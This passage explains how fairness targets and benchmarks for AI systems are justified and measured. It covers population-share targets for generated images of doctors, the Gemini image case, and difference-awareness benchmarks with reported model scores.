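Occupational shares are accurate, and someone who wants to know what the country's doctors look like could reasonably ask for images that match them. But Zheng and colleagues point out that the present workforce is the result of factors including education, barriers to entry and discrimination. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't establish that pictures of doctors should match the statistics; there must also be a purpose for matching them, such as simulating the workforce.

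**Population shares** are the target Zheng and colleagues construct for their own test, but they say that it needs justification too. Their argument, published in August 2026, has four steps:

1. **Say what is being judged, and for what use.** An invented doctor has no true race, so no single picture is a mistake. Only the pattern over many pictures can be judged, here as a portrayal of a present-day society.
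2. **Say whose representation matters, and why.** They choose the residents of the place named in the prompt, on the premise that including or excluding members of that society matters.
3. **Say how to divide the representation.** Without a reason to favour anyone, each resident counts equally, which gives population shares for every occupation.
4. **Choose the categories and data.** They use resident-population statistics where suitable ones exist.

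Someone who rejects any step can see what they would have to replace. Zheng and colleagues admit that naming a place in a prompt does not by itself make its residents the right population. The prompt "a doctor" doesn't name a place, so a developer would first have to choose one, such as the user's country or the whole world.

Using population shares as the target disregards every reason why the workforce differs from the population, just as demographic parity disregards the reasons for a gap in lending. But the argument for using them is different, because nobody gains or loses a medical career when a system draws a doctor. Questions about who is qualified therefore matter less than they do in hiring.

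Zheng and colleagues compared 51,840 characters from six models with their target, covering 12 places and six roles. They scored each model's distance from the target on a scale from 0, for identical shares, to 1, for no overlap. When the prompt required each character to have a stated race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, the models' average distances were between 0.51 and 0.61. A system that depicted only one group, making up a quarter of the population, would score about 0.55. Random variation could explain a distance of only about 0.03.

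All six models were closer on average to equal shares, with distances between 0.46 and 0.56. For a given place, role and attribute, changing the target typically raised or lowered the distance by around 0.3, a larger change than the averages show. An auditor could therefore reach quite different verdicts on the same characters by changing the target.

A large gap between a system's outputs and population shares isn't automatically unfair. Zheng and colleagues say that calling the gap unfair requires two more premises: that distance from a fully justified target measures unfairness, and that their own target is close enough to the justified one. Matching the target wouldn't guarantee fairness either, since a system could show the right number of women as doctors and still portray them all in stereotyped ways.

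### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google paused its AI system Gemini's generation of images of people after it produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Showing a variety of people is defensible when the prompt is "a doctor", because the doctor's race is left open. A request for German soldiers in 1943 leaves much less room for variety because it refers to a real army.

Under the approach of Zheng and colleagues, the mistake comes at the first step, because they treat historical reconstruction as a different use from their own and accept that its purpose may be to reproduce the composition of a real group. Their point that no single picture is a mistake also fails here, because one picture of a historical army can mislead people about who served in it. The case is good evidence against applying one target to every prompt, but it doesn't help much in choosing a target for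 prompts that ask for a doctor without further description.

### Difference awareness

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that developers have trained systems, and researchers have tested them, as if every distinction between groups were unfair. They treat the Gemini images as a symptom of this wider problem. Gemini also recommended the white British actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China, and Claude said that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 rewarded treating groups alike.

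Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. For example, a shop that bans headwear might refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but US law may require it to accommodate a hijab. Four benchmarks concern facts, including law, and the other four depend on values, such as whether to make a special effort to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented. Someone who opposes affirmative action would dispute the answers about recruitment, and Wang and colleagues invite users to choose the benchmarks that fit their own values.

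Each benchmark gives two scores:

- **Difference awareness** is the share of the questions requiring a distinction that the model gets right.
- **Contextual awareness** is the number of those right answers divided by the same number plus the cases where the model wrongly distinguishes between groups that it should treat alike.

A model that always distinguishes between groups, and picks the right group whenever it should distinguish, scores 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness. A model that never distinguishes scores 0 for difference awareness. Random guessing scores one third on both.

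Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B did best on existing fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might deny it after being told to avoid bias.

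Models can also recognise differences between groups too often. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, asked Llama 3 8B only whether a question required recognising such a difference. It answered yes for 89% of the questions, although only about half did. Retraining raised its accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%, entirely through better answers about when to treat groups alike and fewer unusable answers. An intermediate stage of the training led to some biased explanations. In one example, the model correctly accepted that a Catholic diocese could prefer a Catholic to direct religious education, but it justified this by attributing "superior moral understanding" to Catholics. Pan and colleagues added another round of training to correct such explanations.

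Scores on these benchmarks depend heavily on the test's format. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, varied how they presented the answer choices to 13 models and whether the models gave their reasons before or after answering. For a typical model and benchmark, the format explained about 90% of the variance in difference-awareness scores, and variation between repeated runs explained the rest. Changing the format also changed the ranking of models drastically, so a small lead on one version of the test is weak evidence of a real difference between models.

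Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. In October 2026 they reported results for ten models on the four value-based benchmarks. They compared plain questions with two alternatives. In one, the model answered again after a follow-up prompt, usually one asking it to avoid bias. In the other, it first decided whether group membership mattered and then answered. These are the percentages for GPT-5.6 Luna:

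| Benchmark | Difference awareness: plain | After follow-up | Two steps | Overall accuracy: plain | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2 | 0.8 | 41.9 | 57.1 | 68.9 |
| Harmful phrases | 27.1 | 12.0 | 43.6 | 59.5 | 68.9 |
| Affirmative action | 76.8 | 24.8 | 89.7 | 60.4 | 51.9 |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8 | 11.6 | 55.8 | 67.9 | 60.5 |

The follow-up figures average three prompts, one of which just repeated the question, so the fall may have causes other than a request to avoid bias. The two-step method raised difference awareness on all four benchmarks, but it lowered overall accuracy on affirmative action and cultural appropriation. On affirmative action, the model decided in the first step that group membership mattered in 97% of the questions, when it actually mattered in half. Its accuracy there was barely above 50%, the score it would have got by always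 recommending equal treatment.

When Zhang and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to the first step, its overall accuracy rose to 85.9% on affirmative action and 82.3% on cultural appropriation, so its main difficulty on these two subjects was judging whether a difference between groups was relevant. The correct first answer helped much less on the two benchmarks about harm, so the model also had trouble working out what followed from the difference.
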